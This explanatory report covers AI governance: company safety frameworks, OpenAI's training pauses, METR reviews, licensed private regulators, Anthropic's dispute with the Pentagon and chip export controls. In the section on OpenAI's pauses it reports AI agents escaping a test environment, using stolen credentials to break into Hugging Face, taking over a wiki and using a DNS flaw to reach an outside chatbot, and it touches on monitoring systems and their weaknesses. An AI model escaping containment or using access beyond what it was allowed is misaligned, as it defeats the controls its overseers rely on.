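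Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A month later, OpenAI described its own planned framework as part of its progress on the July commitments, according to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. OpenAI published the framework in December, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine companies' policies.

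In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

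The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, with four. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some points were also too easy to earn. For example, companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. But the commitments themselves had a serious weakness. The White House had created no way to check compliance, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether they had kept their commitments.

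### How Anthropic changed a promise

Anthropic's first framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2023 the company wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It reached ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in case the model could help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the promise with the policy then in force.

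| | September 2023 | May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for defining ASL-4 | Before reaching ASL-3 | None |
| What Anthropic would define in advance | Dangerous capabilities, and tests to warn that a model was approaching them | Dangerous capabilities, in general terms |
| What a level refers to | The risk a model poses | A set of safety measures |

Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company's main list of changes did not mention dropping this promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

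There was a case for the change, since in 2023 nobody knew much about what an ASL-4 model would be like. But the warning tests would have committed Anthropic in advance to a particular way of testing whether a model was too dangerous. Without them, Anthropic had more room to decide after it had built the model, when it would also have a commercial reason to release it.

### Which promises are now law

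Some of these promises have since become legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This requirement would make a change like Anthropic's harder to overlook, but would not prevent it.

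An official EU code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on its legal duties in California and the EU. It is separate from the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said also includes practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released, but only some risks from models it uses internally, such as the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

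Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model. California's law mainly holds companies to their own written commitments, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company that promises to pause training within an hour of an alarm may break the law if it takes two hours. It would run much less risk by promising an "appropriate response".

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet.

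On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

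OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing training and tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the work immediately. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it.

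Another model got out on 20 September by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and contacted a chatbot outside OpenAI. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a second model monitoring the first caught it. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed this work on 1 October without live internet access. A central control system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

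Under new rules described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. But in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

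These pauses are good evidence that companies can govern themselves, even when it takes real sacrifice, and can do so faster than a legislature could. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. OpenAI also had a strong interest in acting, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Similar self-interest seems to have helped the nuclear industry's institute succeed.

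However, OpenAI itself decided when the danger had passed, and the public could judge its decisions only from what it chose to disclose. Early in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known but kept quiet. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. Later that month it published reports on six other cases, the earliest from October 2025, and rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. CNA adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them.

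### The dismissal of three researchers

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that it told him this only verbally, without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he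 denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the letter the three researchers published, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The investigation also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denies that it has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and says it is committed to working with outside assessors.

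Readers cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who share secrets, even with a safety organisation, but OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared. OpenAI did not cut off METR altogether. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

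Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious. Many of Boeing's safety representatives already worried about what would happen if they reported pressure, and OpenAI's staff are now less sure what they may tell an outside reviewer. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people within the company. METR is a private nonprofit, so employees who tell it about such a danger don't get the same protection.

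### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report's section on the risks of using AI to automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

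Anthropic then gave METR much more access. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

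METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" to speed up their own research.

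The roadmap argument is plausible because the dangers METR was describing would grow if every developer learned how to go faster. But it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from every public official. A regulator could read the full version in confidence, as bank supervisors read banks' records.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it. In response to the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

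Anthropic has also given six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. But SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's permission to publish.

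Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But Anthropic decides who reviews it and how much they see, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors. METR accepts no payment from the companies it reviews, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depends on them for access. UA.News also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to carry out independent evaluations.

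### A limit on capabilities

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well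 a model predicts text.

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probability a model assigned to each word that actually came next in a text. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). If a model assigned the first of two words a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A more capable model usually has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a company's models could reach without better safeguards.

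Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

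Kaplan's objections are about the measure, and a mixture of tests might answer them. A harder problem is that the limits would be an agreement between competitors. Companies that refused to join could overtake those that joined, and antitrust law might treat an agreement to hold back products as collusion. The agreement would also let a small group of companies decide how capable AI should become, unless a public authority set the limits or had to approve them.

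### Licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving private oversight a legal basis by having government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. If a developer met a body's heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could not sue the developer under tort law. Ball favours certifying whole companies instead of individual models because models change almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date.

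In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making oversight compulsory. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry takes choices about values away from the public. In their scheme, first proposed in 2019, government sets a goal, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent bank transactions. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which works out how to reach the goal. A regulator of banks might, for example, build software that continually samples and checks their transactions. Government audits the regulators' results, and the regulators compete for customers. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying this oversight.

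The most obvious danger is that companies will pick the most lenient regulator. Suppose one regulator requires three months of testing before a release, another requires one month, and each month of delay costs the developer US$50 million. Choosing the lenient regulator saves the developer US$100 million, probably far more than any difference in fees. Both proposals rely on government to prevent this by supervising the private regulators.

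Supervision by results should work reasonably well for fraud, because banks process so many transactions that a regulator's laxity would soon be visible in the fraud figures. It works badly for rare disasters. If the strict regulator's customers have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the lenient one's have a 2 percent chance, the probability that neither group causes one in ten years is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 74 percent. Government would most likely see no catastrophes under either regulator, even though one was allowing twice the risk. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every case, and catastrophic risk from frontier models looks like one of the harder cases.

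An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI regulators could be assigned and paid in the same way, but random assignment would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve oversight methods.

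The other major objection is that the public might not be able to contest what a private regulator decides. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, voters could at least replace the politicians who set the goal. But the scheme also allows goals such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents, so the private regulator has to decide what is reasonable, much as the EU's standards committee has to decide what accuracy is "appropriate". People affected by the decision would need to see the regulator's reasoning and have a right to appeal to a public body.

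Ball's scheme would take away a remedy that people already have. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's savings, the victim can now at least try to sue the developer and make it explain its precautions in court. If the developer were certified, the victim could sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find. The scheme could still be worthwhile if certification prevented many such crimes, but a legislature should want evidence of that before it grants the protection. A trial period would be safer than a permanent exemption, which companies would lobby to keep.

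### Asking the public

AI companies have sometimes asked the public what their models should do, and this has changed a few decisions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, as it described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). It later added a principle on respect for disability rights from this exercise to the list it used to train its Claude 3 models.

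OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. The company reported in *Collective alignment* (2025) that people mostly agreed with the document, and that it had changed some passages where they did not.

These were real changes, but they concerned how a chatbot answers its users. The companies did not ask people in either exercise whether to release a dangerous model, where to set a safety threshold or when to resume training after an accident. They also chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

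Facebook once went further and promised to follow its users' votes on policy changes if at least 30 percent of users took part. In 2012 about 668,000 people voted on changes that included abolishing the voting system, and 88 percent preferred to keep the existing rules. But Facebook had about a billion users, so the vote needed some 300 million participants to be binding, and the company went ahead with the changes.

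## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain as a national security risk. Congress had placed few restrictions on either use, so the limits depended on a contract and the Pentagon's own policies.

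### Existing limits and their gaps

No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

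The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, so a commander may not use one to attack civilians deliberately. But the Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it. Congress has required reports on changes to the directive and on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves, but it has not set limits of its own.

The law on surveillance is older and more detailed. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap somebody in the United States for foreign intelligence. These rules mainly govern how the government collects information, and much less how it analyses what it already holds or can buy. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and didn't think it needed a warrant. In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop such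 purchases, but the Senate did not.

A shortage of analysts used to limit what an agency could learn from data on people's movements, purchases and posts. An AI model could combine that data into individual profiles of millions of people, and Congress wrote most of the relevant law before that was possible.

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" leaves a great deal to the Pentagon's discretion, because it permits any use the law has not yet addressed. It would still not permit an illegal wiretap.

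### From contract to exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail, and most of its account is undisputed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to US$200 million. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while those restrictions were in force.

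That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a speech in which Hegseth said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

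Relations worsened over a military operation after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted in court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use.

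On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this.

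On 3 March Hegseth signed two formal designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, each under a different statute, but negotiations continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was leading the talks and had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review exclusions under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The company challenged its designation under a second statute, along with the orders of 27 February, in a district court in California. The two statutes define supply-chain risk differently.

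| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

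In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert hostile acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters didn't discuss any.

The Pentagon had also changed its technical argument. Michael's risk assessment warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

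In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the broader wording of FASCSA literally. He held that Anthropic manipulates its product by deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with what he called "noble intentions". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

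The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to worry, since Claude had already refused some requests from government users and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about its use in a live operation. The evidence of refusals was thin. The best-documented example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, no test can cover every situation that arises in war, so a commander could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", a phrase from the opinion quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

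Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, sabotage and malice, and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially declared threats to national security. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Under the majority's reading, the company could count as a risk because it could deny the government access.

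Both readings have drawbacks. Under the majority's reading, nearly every software maker manipulates its product, so the definition gives suppliers little protection and they have to rely on the law's other safeguards, such as the rule that exclusion must be necessary. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could not use FASCSA against an honest supplier whose product might fail in combat. It could stop buying from that supplier, but it argued in California that this would not deal adequately with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. The change in statutory wording also favours the majority, because Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate.

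### Whether the government punished speech

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the statutes' wording doesn't explain. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's assessment listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused the contract clause. The Pentagon had done business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety, and excluded it only after the refusal.

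The rulings differ partly because Lin was judging more than a procurement decision. The orders of 27 February covered agencies with no military role and companies' private dealings with Anthropic, which is hard to justify as a response to a disagreement over one clause. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. But the two judges also drew opposite conclusions from much the same history, and a higher court may have to choose between them.

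Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so even if Anthropic had won completely in both courts, the military could still have bought AI without Anthropic's restrictions.

### The request for a rehearing

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges interfering in military supply during a war. In the California case, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

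On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, it argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

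By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, although Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

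### What other developers accepted

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. Axios had reported that month that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to have secured the guarantees that Anthropic could not get, but relied more on OpenAI's own safeguards than on contractual prohibitions. The contract language OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred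 to those rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not loosen it by changing its policy. But the limit went little further than the existing Pentagon directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. OpenAI's staff protested, a senior executive left, and the rate at which people deleted its app rose by nearly 300 percent. Altman then admitted the deal was "sloppy" and said he was revising it, as TAG24's *Anthropic CEO vows to fight Pentagon's unprecedented supply chain risk designation* reports. OpenAI later announced a new clause against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

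Public pressure changed the terms only after OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed, and only as far as both were willing to accept. A ban on "intentional" surveillance also leaves open what happens when an agency collects Americans' data while looking for something else.

### The case for government control

Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Katsas similarly ended the majority opinion by writing that the President and the Secretary of War must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Voters can remove a president who uses force badly but have no vote on who runs Anthropic.

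Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, also makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*: a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer with minutes to respond to a missile attack could hardly wait for the company's response. Even this role would worry a commander, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

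The weakness of the government's position is that elections are a poor check on secret decisions. Voters may never learn how the military uses a model, and the executive usually interprets the relevant law for itself. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This may well be sincere, but it doesn't bind the next defence secretary.

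### The case for a company's right to refuse

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the restrictions covered "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", in remarks quoted by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two could not agree.

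A manufacturer often knows its product's faults better than the customer does, and the example of Boeing's engineers shows the danger of keeping quiet about them. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) adds a constitutional argument based on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. Özden thinks the same principle protects Anthropic, because satisfying the Pentagon would have meant creating new models that would not refuse the disputed work.

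But it isn't clear that new models were necessary. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Özden's argument would fit best if the government had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, because declining to buy from a company doesn't force it to make anything.

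Anthropic's position also has an accountability problem. If the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, Anthropic would have had a say in what counted as mass surveillance and when autonomous weapons had become reliable enough to allow. It could also have dropped the restrictions for commercial reasons, as it has removed a promise from its safety framework before. The public would have had no part in these decisions.

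A company has less power to block a military use when its competitors can supply the same capability. Because the Pentagon could use other companies' models, Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the military from doing anything, so Hegseth's charge that it wanted "veto power" was exaggerated. The refusal also gave Americans little protection from surveillance. If only one developer could supply some crucial capability, its refusal would come much closer to a veto, and the government's objection would be stronger.

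### The case for legislation

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued in Lawfare in February 2026 that Congress should set the rules for military AI. In his view, bargaining between a defence secretary and a chief executive gives the public no say and produces no lasting limits. Amodei has also called for regulation covering every American frontier developer, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

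The history of interrogation policy supports Rozenshtein on the second point. In 2009 President Obama issued an executive order that limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. Any later president could have revoked the order, so in 2015 Congress put a similar limit into the annual defence bill. A contract is even weaker, because it binds only one supplier and lasts only until the parties renegotiate it.

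Legislation would not guarantee strict limits. Congress could expressly allow autonomous weapons, or copy the directive's phrase about "appropriate" human judgement and leave the Pentagon to interpret it. A detailed ban might become outdated, or rule out defences against missiles too fast for people to stop. But legislators would have to vote on these choices in public. A company that still objected could refuse to sell without claiming to fill a gap in the law.

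Congress has not passed a law limiting either disputed use. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Congress could learn from such reports when something had gone wrong, but they wouldn't settle which uses are allowed.

Congress's inaction meets most of the conditions for calling a missing rule a choice. The dispute was front-page news, Congress had the power to legislate, and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause took effect in the meantime. Hegseth notified the relevant committees of the section 3252 designation in March, and Congress did not ask him for the missing explanation of milder measures. It is less clear that the situation has become harder to reverse, because Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, and a limit in the next one would bind the Pentagon regardless of its agreements with suppliers.

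## Chip export licences in place of international AI rules

No treaty governs who may build the most capable AI models, and no legislature can pass a law for the whole world as Congress can for the American military's use of AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't restrict who may train a model. Instead, the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settles much of the question by deciding which foreign companies may buy advanced AI chips.

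### How a licence works

Whether a chip needs an export licence depends on its processing power, its destination and its end user. BIS measures processing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Sellers generally need a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it has a TPP of about 15,800.

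The seller applies to BIS, naming the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. Other departments, such as Defense and State, can review the application. The result depends largely on the policy BIS has announced for that type of chip. An application will almost certainly fail under a "presumption of denial", while case-by-case review lets BIS weigh each sale and attach conditions.

The rules also cover chips from foreign factories. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, but they fall under US export law because TSMC uses American technology. The licence requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered, as guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed in May, so a seller needs a licence even to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

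Chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Anyone can copy software, and researchers can change employers, but somebody has to manufacture and ship every chip. The few companies that can make the best ones all depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. When BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* also reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot cancelled a US$150 million lease of Nvidia chips.

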